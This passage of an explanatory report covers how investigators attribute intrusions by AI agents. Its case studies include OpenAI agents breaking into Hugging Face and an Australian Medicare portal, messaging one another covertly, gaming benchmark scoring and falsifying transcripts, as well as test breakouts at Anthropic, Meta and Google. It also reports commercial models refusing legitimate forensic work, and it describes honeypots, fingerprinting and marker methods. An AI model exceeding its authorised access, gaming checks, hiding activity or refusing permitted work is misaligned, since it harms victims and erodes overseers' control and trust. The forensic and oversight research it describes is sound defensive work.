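Other traces suggested that the intruder was an AI but did not show who owned it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists several, including repeated actions and invented text in the logs. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* adds that the agents redid steps that had already worked, probably because parallel copies lost track of one another, and mixed skilled moves with malformed and pointless commands. A criminal's agents might well leave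 the same traces. Researchers have since tested how far such traces can identify a particular model or its owner.

The best clues to the agents' purpose were what they accessed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a fuller timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with two hacking benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyberGym. Those datasets would be of little use to a thief or a spy but valuable to someone taking the tests. The agents had also scattered harmless benchmark code around the network. Responders often could not distinguish it from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence, so they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure as a precaution.

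Those clues were harder to interpret in mid-July than they are now. The agents had also taken working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, as a spy or an extortionist would. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had separated real damage from "decoy activity", so it may have mistaken some of what the agents left behind for deliberate deception.

After OpenAI's announcement, Delangue (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. The disclosure of 16 July does not mention this suspicion, and people tend to remember their correct guesses. Sophistication had misled observers of the JPMorgan hack, and this agent was also quite clumsy. Even if Hugging Face did suspect a leading laboratory, the agent could have come from any of several.

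Much of the detail in the July timeline came from the agents' own logs. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face was lucky to retrieve some of these logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. A careful human operator would probably have wiped that machine. Hugging Face rebuilt about 17,600 actions from the logs and compared them with its own records. The agents had encrypted many of their commands but left keys behind, which made the commands easier to decode.

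### How the two companies made the match

The alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of accounts inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders linked it to a run of the ExploitGym test. They then found that agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI identifies only as "Organization 1". The account belonged to a user whose login details had been exposed on the internet.

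The files from that account included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July so that Hugging Face could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It said its investigation had also found the same outside account and an OpenAI hostname, the network name of one of OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI wrote that the shared credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. This caution was sensible, because its agents had used Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and a second intruder could have found some of the same ones. The outside account was much stronger evidence. OpenAI found it by tracing its agents' activity outwards, while Hugging Face found it by tracing its intruder back. An unrelated intruder was very unlikely to have used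 the same account in the same few days.

The hostname alone would have been weak evidence, because an attacker who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted it. But a forger could hardly have put matching files where OpenAI's own investigators would find them. Unlike Olympic Destroyer's forged header, the hostname was supported by a second set of records, and no single outsider controlled both sets. The clues were not fully independent, though, because the credentials came from the shared account.

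Neither company could have made this match alone, the difficulty Chocron and colleagues described. They might have made it sooner if Hugging Face's post of 16 July had included the hostname and the outside account, because OpenAI's staff could have searched for both that day. OpenAI asked on 17 July about the safety of its own data, but nobody seems to have compared records. Hugging Face had reasons for caution, since publishing the hostname would have pointed at a company that might have been another victim, but it could have sent the details privately to the large AI developers.

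The match identified the machine and the operator behind the intrusion. It did not show that the agents had acted without instructions, because an OpenAI employee could have directed them. Evidence on that question had to come from the agents' transcripts, which only OpenAI held.

### Earlier signs at OpenAI

OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave on at least three occasions before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through shared software and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

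The third sign came on 4 July, when the agents overloaded a shared system and caused an outage. Investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, the company believed it had solved the problem.

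Each time, staff diagnosed a problem inside OpenAI's own network and apparently did not ask whether the agents had reached anyone else's. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Delangue was more critical, telling Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, that analysing agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring".

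In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for flaws in the site, according to outside researchers cited in *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report that CNA published in September. OpenAI had already disclosed that agents used exposed Hugging Face accounts that month, but said it had no evidence linking this to the July break-in.

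A government official investigating an AI intrusion might ask each large developer whether its models were involved. Because OpenAI had missed the signs, an honest employee asked on 17 July could have said that the company knew of no involvement, even though its systems held the evidence. A denial is more reliable if the developer has searched its records for specific details that the victim supplied.

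### The models that refused to investigate

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models. It had to send them large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they looked like an attacker's. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

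The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Staff used it to do in hours what would usually have taken days, and kept the stolen credentials and attack records inside the company. Keeping them there is an advantage when nobody knows whose model carried out the attack, because an investigator using a hosted model could be sending evidence to the company responsible.

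David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, used the episode to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, but advised other companies to set up a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident. If providers dropped their filters for anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, attackers would make the same claim. Providers can avoid this by vetting defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller access. An agency that applies only after an attack has begun may have to wait for approval.

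Some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that a ban would have denied Hugging Face the model it used, but accepted that Chinese models could contain backdoors. That risk would matter more to a government agency if China were a suspect. Running the model on the agency's own computers would keep the evidence private, but a backdoored model could still leave incriminating details out of its summary. The agency would need to check important findings against the original logs or with an unrelated model.

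### An outside check on OpenAI's account

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at its offices between late July and mid-August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

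They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. The transcripts contain instructions to attack, but these came from agents assigning work to other agents. These findings are the best public evidence that no person directed the break-in.

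Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Both accounts describe cheating on a test, and the difference would not change the response. But it shows that investigators can disagree about an AI agent's aims even with a written record of its reasoning, which the victim of an unknown agent is unlikely to have. A later breach of a government system made it more pressing to decide whether such conduct should be called hostile.

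The assessment has limits. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published version, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. A small part of the relevant activity was missing. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had AI agents do much of the reading, though they say such agents are often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or check the claims in its report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text.

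The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale. A developer's log is therefore better evidence when investigators can compare it with records from another source, as they could here with Hugging Face's.

### If the developer had been silent, careless or foreign

If OpenAI had kept no records of its agents' work, Hugging Face would still have had the hostname and the logs from the outside machine. Those might have been enough to identify OpenAI as the operator, but they would have been much weaker evidence that no employee had ordered the break-in. OpenAI would have had little evidence to offer in its defence.

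If OpenAI had stayed silent, investigators would have had to follow a trail through accounts and machines belonging to people who had nothing to do with the attack, much as the Solar Sunrise trail ran through universities. The hostname might have exposed OpenAI eventually, or the police might have obtained records from the outside service. Prosecutors can force an American company to hand over documents, but they need to know which company to ask. State officials already knew that when, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August and other states asked it to preserve documents.

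In *The five-day gap*, Cameron, a legal technology analyst, writes that a victim may have to notify regulators, customers and insurers before it knows whether the intruder was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test. In this case the public waited five days for the answer, and Cameron stresses that it came from the party that held the missing facts. A victim cannot count on such a party to come forward.

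Schneier thought the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. American investigators would have found a Chinese hostname, stolen credentials and copies of an American company's private code. An American subpoena would have been of little use in Beijing. If the company had explained that its agents were only trying to cheat on a test, many officials would have taken this for a cover story.

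China's legal responsibility would have depended on whether a private company or a state body had run the test, which would also have been hard to check. The company could have supported its story by letting foreign researchers read the transcripts, as OpenAI let METR do, but the Chinese government might have forbidden that. In that case, the best evidence for the innocent explanation would have been Hugging Face's own records, which showed that the intruder had opened five datasets linked to hacking tests and no other customer data.

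## June–December 2026: an AI breach of a government system and what to call it

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began checking what else its agents had done that year. By 12 August its security team had recorded that one had entered an Australian government data portal nearly eight weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. That description seems to leave out agents working under human direction, such as those in the 2025 spying campaign, whose targets included government agencies.

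The portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, lets the public generate reports on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of the company's account. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It then discovered a way into the non-public part of the portal and searched technical files and source code for the figure.

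The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time.

### Where the time went

OpenAI gave notice of the breach just under 83 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, which are 84 days apart, but the first date is in US time and the second in Australian time. The public learned of the breach two weeks after the notice.

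| Stage | Dates in Australia | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has no record of the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| OpenAI's email waits in an inbox | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The agency confirms a flaw and tells Australia's cyber authorities | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | About 19 September | 4 days |
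| Albanese announces the breach | 24 September | 5 days |

OpenAI's failure to see what its agent was doing caused nearly two-thirds of the delay before the notice. The company chose to wait the remaining 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, the paper reports. Prompt notice in August would still have reached Australia almost eight weeks after the breach.

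OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day. They began testing the reported flaw on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

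Albanese told reporters in New York that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government was slow too. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November show that the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Information Age reports that by then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

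### What Australian officials took it to be

The timeline contains no sign that any Australian body noticed the agent in June. Services Australia started looking only after it read OpenAI's email. The email described a "security vulnerability", so the agency's head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability", meaning a weakness that somebody might exploit. Officials first treated the matter as a software flaw, and they knew from the start which company was responsible.

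For that reason, the case is little evidence of whether a government can recognise an AI intruder. Nobody in Canberra had to choose between a foreign state, a criminal and a machine. The case does show that an intruder could run commands on a government server without setting off an alarm that anyone acted on. A foreign spy who found the same weakness might also have gone unnoticed, and would not have reported it by email. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, a security company, thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government had taken to detect the incident (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

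### Whether the agent broke in

Some security researchers doubted that there had been a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) examined archived copies of the portal's code. The code sent anyone using the statistics service to a guest entrance that required no password. It may also have published the "internal" file names that Albanese mentioned. The files the agent wrote to the server might have been chart images, because the portal had created one for every chart request since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

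The guest entrance would explain how the agent got in without a password, but it explains the agent's later actions less well. OpenAI said in its email, before any public criticism, that the model had made the server carry out instructions and had read parts of internal program files. Services Australia then confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. On 28 September, three days after the article appeared, OpenAI added that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials. OpenAI was under threat of a police referral, so it had little reason to admit to more than its model did. The agent's activity logs could settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when the article came out.

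OpenAI's account of the credentials had changed by then. The email of 10 September said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed any credentials. The company may have learned more in between, but its assurance that the agent saw no patient records comes from the same review. By early October, no independent party had confirmed that assurance.

OpenAI also named three other Australian bodies whose sites its models had used, though these cases are less clear. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model researching crime figures sent requests through a public mapping tool and got back application settings, operational jobs and logs, and technical information about the website. At Victoria's health department, agents found and used an exposed access key, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether the information should have been accessible. At the Institute of Health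 and Welfare, agents downloaded data that was apparently public and tried but failed to get past access controls.

The company told the institute only on 24 September. It said this was because the activity fell below its disclosure thresholds, which it did not specify. Failed attempts to get past access controls would interest an investigator even if the agents took nothing private. On 2 October OpenAI disclosed a breach at another agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

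### A reconstruction from public records

Outsiders could recover part of what happened without OpenAI's logs. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rogue Agents Investigation* how their team at the company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating the case using only public data, such as web archives and published scans of websites.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, had already linked similar activity to OpenAI, and OpenAI had said that much of it overlapped with cases it was reviewing. Asymmetric did not have to identify the operator from scratch, so its work is better evidence of what the agents did than of whether outsiders could have discovered who operated them.

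The records suggest that the agents had ordinary research tasks. They searched for Australian prescription statistics, United Nations trade figures and data on American universities. One surviving message, from 21 June, two days after the Medicare breach, asks for exact prescription data for local areas in Victoria. It closely resembles the task that OpenAI later described. Because it predates the company's first public statement by three months, it supports OpenAI's explanation without relying on the company's word.

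The agents also behaved like intruders. Majid and colleagues found them probing for exposed files on a climate research site and trying to make a US Education Department database return extra records. The team did not find that either attempt succeeded. The agents did reach test versions of several organisations' websites, including the Australian health institute's. Some of these test sites returned data, all of which the team believes was public.

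Some of the agents' methods for getting around their restrictions left records erased or inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. The gaps do not prove that the agents were hiding anything. A website administrator, for example, deleted the message about Victoria, which survives only because somebody had saved a copy. Services Australia's server logs would be a better source, if the agency still had them after 83 days.

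### Intrusions during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's Claude models, like OpenAI's models, got into other organisations' systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, all of which happened during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people could have installed it.

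Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company still judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate one reported by British government testers.

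Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's, which involved three companies, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). Confirming that an intrusion happened during a test helps to rule out misuse by a customer, but it does not establish whether the model or the design of the test was at fault.

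Anthropic later reviewed its transcripts for unauthorised interactions between its own models and Australian systems. It told the parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it had found none, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

### "Rogue", "misaligned" or "negligent"

People described the Medicare breach in several ways. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, wrote about models "going rogue". OpenAI said it had found the breach while reviewing "misaligned model activity". The Australian government's inquiry has a more neutral title, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

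These labels partly describe different things, so one breach could deserve all of them. "Misaligned" describes how the agent behaved, "negligent" describes how the company behaved, and "criminal" is a legal judgment about a person or an organisation. "Rogue" is the least useful to an investigator, because people use it both for an agent that took a forbidden shortcut and for one that has turned against its makers. It also draws attention away from the company that gave the agent its task and its internet connection.

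The Medicare agent could be called misaligned and reckless because OpenAI wanted an answer from published statistics and the agent used means the company had not authorised. Albanese said the portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way round the restriction. If the portal in fact let every visitor in, the agent may not have realised it was doing anything unauthorised, and recklessness would be harder to argue. Its conduct would still be misaligned, because OpenAI did not intend it to get the figure that way.

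Another explanation is that the agents were gaming a test. The evidence for this is strongest at Hugging Face, where agents tried to trick the automatic scoring. It fits the Medicare portal case less well, because that agent seems to have been looking for the true figure. Finding a correct answer by forbidden means is different from faking one, although training that rewards only the final score could encourage both.

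Anthropic's four cases are the best examples of a misconfigured test. A model that believes it is attacking a simulation is doing what its testers asked, but a mistake in the network setup makes the attack real. In the Australian case, OpenAI gave the agent a research task that involved looking up real public websites, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it told the agent they were simulated. OpenAI's mistake was to let the agent work on those sites without enough restraint or supervision.

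The case for calling it negligence is that OpenAI ran an experimental model with fewer safeguards than its public products on the live internet, and took 54 days to record that the model had entered a government server. Staff had also noticed other agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, more than three weeks before the Medicare breach. In the company's defence, it found the breach itself, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and reported it to the government, which had not noticed. Negligence in law also usually requires a duty of care and some damage. Services Australia contributed by running a portal with a flaw that outsiders could reach, though that would not excuse whoever used the flaw.

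The breach could be called a crime because somebody's software entered a government computer without permission, ran commands there and took credentials. A human hacker who did the same would expect a police investigation. Albanese said he would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. Intent is difficult to establish because no employee is known to have wanted the breach. By early October there was no reported finding that the access was unlawful.

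### Evidence that could separate these descriptions

An investigator would start with the instructions the agent was given. If an employee told it to enter the portal, this was misuse and probably a crime. If it was falsely told that the portal was a simulation, that would point to a badly run test. If it was given a research question and no such assurance, the main candidates are misalignment and negligence. The public knows the Medicare agent's task only from OpenAI's description, although the message that Asymmetric Security found makes that description more believable.

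Records of the agent's reasoning can show what it believed. If it noted that the portal was off limits and carried on, it was reckless. If it took the guest entrance for an ordinary public service, it made a mistake. If it planned how to satisfy a scoring program without finding the statistic, it was gaming the test. OpenAI says the agent was looking for the statistic throughout, but by early October the company had not published the records needed to check this. It did let outside researchers read the transcripts from the Hugging Face breach, and they disagreed with the company about the agents' aims.

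Concealment would suggest that an agent knew someone would object. Anthropic's finding that its models hid nothing therefore fits recklessness or a false belief better than a deliberate plan. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model convinced it is in a simulation has no reason to hide. Investigators would also have to distinguish records an agent deliberately erased from those a website routinely deleted.

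Developers can also rerun the task under identical conditions to check whether the behaviour was a fluke, but this does not show whether the test or the model was at fault, since either would produce the same result again. Changing one condition is more useful. If a model stops attacking once its testers tell it that the systems are real, its false belief that they were not was probably the main cause. If it continues, the model itself is the problem. Public records offer a rough substitute for this experiment in the case of the OpenAI agents. Majid and colleagues examined reports of activity between March and September, in which agents with unrelated research questions seem to have probed one website after another when they could not get an answer. That looks like a habit, which weakens any claim that the Medicare breach was a single accident.

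None of these cases shows hostility towards a state. The Medicare agent was apparently looking for a statistic that the Australian government happened to hold. The wider pattern of targets also fits a search for figures. Agents linked to OpenAI probed American agencies, a UN trade body, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. An agent that meant to harm Australia would have had little reason to look up American university data. In Anthropic's cases, the models were carrying out test assignments, and the reports on Meta and Google concern companies.

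The evidence about the Medicare portal is weaker than that about Hugging Face because it comes mostly from the operator. Unreleased logs could in principle reveal another motive. But an agent hostile to Australia would probably have tried to damage the portal or keep its access, and OpenAI reported no evidence that this agent deleted data or set up a lasting way back in.

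## 2024–2026: what traces reveal about an AI intruder

Australian officials knew whose agent had entered the Medicare portal because its operator told them. Without such a message, investigators have to start from the traces in the victim's systems. They need to find out whether the intruder was an AI, which model it was, whose account it used and whether anyone intended the intrusion. They can often recognise an AI this way, but can seldom determine what anyone intended from traces alone.

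### Was it an AI?

A decoy server, or honeypot, looks like a badly protected computer but has no real users, so almost everyone who logs in is an intruder. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) put decoys online at ten internet addresses in various countries. They hid instructions, such as a request to type a particular code, in the text that appears when someone connects or runs a command. An ordinary attack program would ignore these instructions, but an AI agent or a person might follow them. To tell the two apart, Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies. Their own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people need several seconds to read and type.

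Speed alone would not have identified AI agents, because most ordinary attack programs also responded in under 1.7 seconds. In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight looked like possible AI agents. One intruder obeyed the hidden instructions but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, and was probably a person. Even if the test wrongly flagged only one ordinary attempt in a million, it would have produced about eight false alarms.

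Newer models recognise such instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested them on five models in 30 simulated attacks. The agents often responded, which would still have exposed them as AI, but none named its own model. In the 21 attacks examined more closely, every agent recognised the request as a trick, and 12 concluded that the server was a trap. The agents also told their operators, so a defender who uses this test may reveal the decoy to the attackers.

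An intruder's ordinary behaviour can also be revealing. In the summer of 2026 the security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that it believed an AI agent had run from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder got in through a server used for building AI applications, moved on to another organisation's database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. When it created an administrator account and failed to log in, it was testing two possible causes at once within 12 seconds, and 31 seconds after the failure it sent a 15-line correction that fixed the fault. Its throwaway commands were full of comments explaining its choices, such as which databases were worth most. It also acted on plain-language text on the target machine that a scanning program would not have understood.

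A person working unaided could hardly have written the correction in 31 seconds, and a fixed script could have retried quickly but not diagnosed the fault. A person could still have been steering an AI, however. CyberScoop reported that the agent did not carry out every step, and Clark could not establish where the agent got the database password, which a person may have supplied.

Invented details are hard to use as evidence. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example in programming documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address is a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, and the attacker may own it. Clark could not tell which explanation was right.

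If the intruder used a website, its clicks and network connections may reveal what it is. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site that recorded both, and sent six web agents, some people and some conventional crawlers to use it. One page had a button that appeared only when the mouse passed over a panel, but a visitor reading the page's code could find it without moving the mouse. Using all the recorded features, their program identified every type of visitor correctly. After only three requests from a visitor, it scored a little over 60% on F1, a measure that reaches 100% when there are no missed cases or false alarms. The perfect result comes from one purpose-built site and only six agents. A program trained this way would have to put an unfamiliar agent into one of the groups it was trained on.

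In the medicines register, forty entries at perfectly even intervals would suggest a script. Investigators should look for an entry that the intruder reworded after the form rejected it, because a script that replays old records would not do that.

### Which model?

Investigators can try to identify a model by comparing its behaviour with samples from known models, a method called fingerprinting. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a tracker recorded their clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and pauses. F1 scores for identifying a model from these records ranged from 45% to 96%, depending on the model and the set of tasks, compared with about 7% for guessing.

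All the models in that test used the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. When Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the harness, accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on examples from both harnesses brought the average score back to between 74% and 81%. Their program was also poor at detecting models that were not on its list. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was listed, but when it was not, the program did worse than chance at detecting it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks. Investigators could therefore mistake a new model for a familiar one. The programs in the WhisperGate experiment had a similar limitation, because they had to choose from ten Russian groups.

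Pasquini and colleagues got better results by making the intruder write. One of their decoys appeared to hold passwords for electricity substations. To get them, an agent had to state which model it was, which the decoy presented as a routine technical requirement, and then write short documents such as a log entry for planned maintenance. The researchers used a program to compare the wording with samples from 15 models. Across three decoys, the stated name alone identified the model in 84 to 90% of attacks. Writing style alone was right about half the time, but it helped when an agent gave no usable name. On the two decoys that collected both, combining them identified the model in 90 to 92% of attacks, even when the agent's goal or harness was new to the program.

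Of the 16,925 names the agents gave for themselves, 7,854 were wrong, and 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. An investigator who finds "Claude" in a server log therefore has little reason to suspect Anthropic's model in particular. To deal with this, the researchers listed the common false names and used the first name that was not on the list. In a smaller test, operators told six models to give a false name. The share of correct identifications by stated name fell from 95% to 8%, while the share by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

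A decoy can also identify the harness. One decoy left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded when the caller gave up, since harnesses have different time limits. It also offered passwords that some harnesses partly hide before the model sees them, so an attempt to log in with a shortened password pointed to one of those harnesses. This method correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of attacks.

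A government department that has set no such trap has less evidence. Pasquini and colleagues mention an earlier system that identified a model's family from its typed commands in 98% of sessions, but it was tested on only seven models in one scenario. Operators' mistakes may help more. In one 2026 campaign, investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified a DeepSeek model and its harness because the attacker had left session logs exposed.

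In 2024 researchers also showed, in a theoretical study, that some classes of language model cannot be identified from their outputs alone. They treated each model as the set of texts it could write, and asked whether an investigator who saw more and more of its output would eventually settle on the right model.

The argument builds on a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Suppose the suspects include one model that can write any text and an unlimited number of others, each restricted to a finite list of texts. Whatever the investigator has read so far could have come from the unrestricted model or from a restricted one whose list contains exactly those texts. An investigator who eventually names the unrestricted model will be wrong if a restricted one was repeating itself, but always holding back to avoid that mistake means never identifying the unrestricted model when it is the author.

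The theorem assumes an infinite number of suspects whose abilities overlap. If the number is finite and the models involve no chance, enough output will identify the right one. Real models choose words partly by chance, and the researchers proved that even some finite groups of models that do this cannot be told apart. They did not prove this for every group, so the result does not contradict the experiments with 14 or 15 models, where the task was to make a best guess from a short list using how often each model behaved in a certain way.

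The practical difficulty is the length of the list. Anyone can add a candidate by fine-tuning an open-weight model (training it further on new data). The same researchers estimated that the number of candidates doubles about every six months, even if people fine-tune each open model on no more than one new dataset.

Even investigators who correctly identify the model learn little about who is operating it. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, but a gang in Brazil can download its models as easily as a ministry in Beijing.

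### Whose account?

If the agent used a model on a company's servers, that company probably has a record of the account. Chocron and colleagues, who described how the evidence is split between victim and host, also propose a way of joining the two halves:

1. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive content where it expects the agent to read it.
2. It notes when the agent read the content, then sends the content and a narrow time window to the companies that host AI models.
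3. Each company searches the requests that its models received during that window.
4. A company that finds matches ranks the sessions and looks up the accounts behind them. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the details to the authority for investigation.

The simplest marker is a made-up reference code. In simulated conversations and hacking exercises, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted. Web agents sometimes drop parts of a page before passing it to the model. When another AI model extracted the text first, more than 60% of each type of visible code still got through.

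Codes disappear if the operator's software rewrites incoming text, so the researchers also tested markers made of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a way of speaking. They picked five features at random and counted a conversation as a match if it contained at least three of them. Other kinds of session had to contain at least four.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found after general rewording |
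|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% |

An operator who knew the method could weaken it much further. In conversations, the share found fell to 19%.

False matches matter more at the scale of a real service. If a company had 100,000 conversations under way in the time window, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 innocent matches. A stricter setting cut the rate to 0.2%, which would still produce 200 innocent matches, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. Repeating the test with new features would reduce the number of false matches. If the errors were independent, two rounds at 1.5% would leave about 20. Such a match is enough reason for a company to look more closely at an account, but not enough evidence for a government to accuse its owner.

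Investigators can plant a marker only while an agent is active, and the agent that wrote the forty register entries had finished by Monday. But Chocron and colleagues point out that any long enough piece of text can serve as a marker if it is unique within the time window. The register may have shown the agent a new record number each time it saved an entry. The department could ask hosting companies to search for those forty numbers in requests from the eleven minutes on Saturday night. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations similarly in July 2026, through details both had found. The search would fail if the companies had already deleted their logs, so the department should ask them at once to preserve them.

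The account used to run the agent may belong to another victim. Clark warns that attackers can run agents on stolen credentials, and the intruder he describes searched for keys to several companies' AI services. If the account was stolen, investigators would need to find out where the requests came from and who paid for the machine that sent them. A cloud provider that rented out the machine may have payment details and records of its connections, but not necessarily the agent's instructions.

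Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases with platform records, financial trails and court orders, but argue that this takes too long when there are many incidents. A government investigating one serious breach may therefore gain less from their method than a platform handling thousands of complaints.

Another proposal is to give every agent an identifier that the sites it visits can record. A digital signature would let a site check that the identifier was genuine, which matters because agents in the decoy tests often gave false names. Identifiers would work best for operators with nothing to hide, such as a company whose agent misbehaves during a test. If the agent in the Medicare portal had carried one, the server's own logs might have identified OpenAI in June. A criminal would leave the identifier off or steal one, and law-abiding users would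 have to reveal something about themselves to every site. Chocron and colleagues designed their method to avoid that constant disclosure.

### Do AI attackers look alike?

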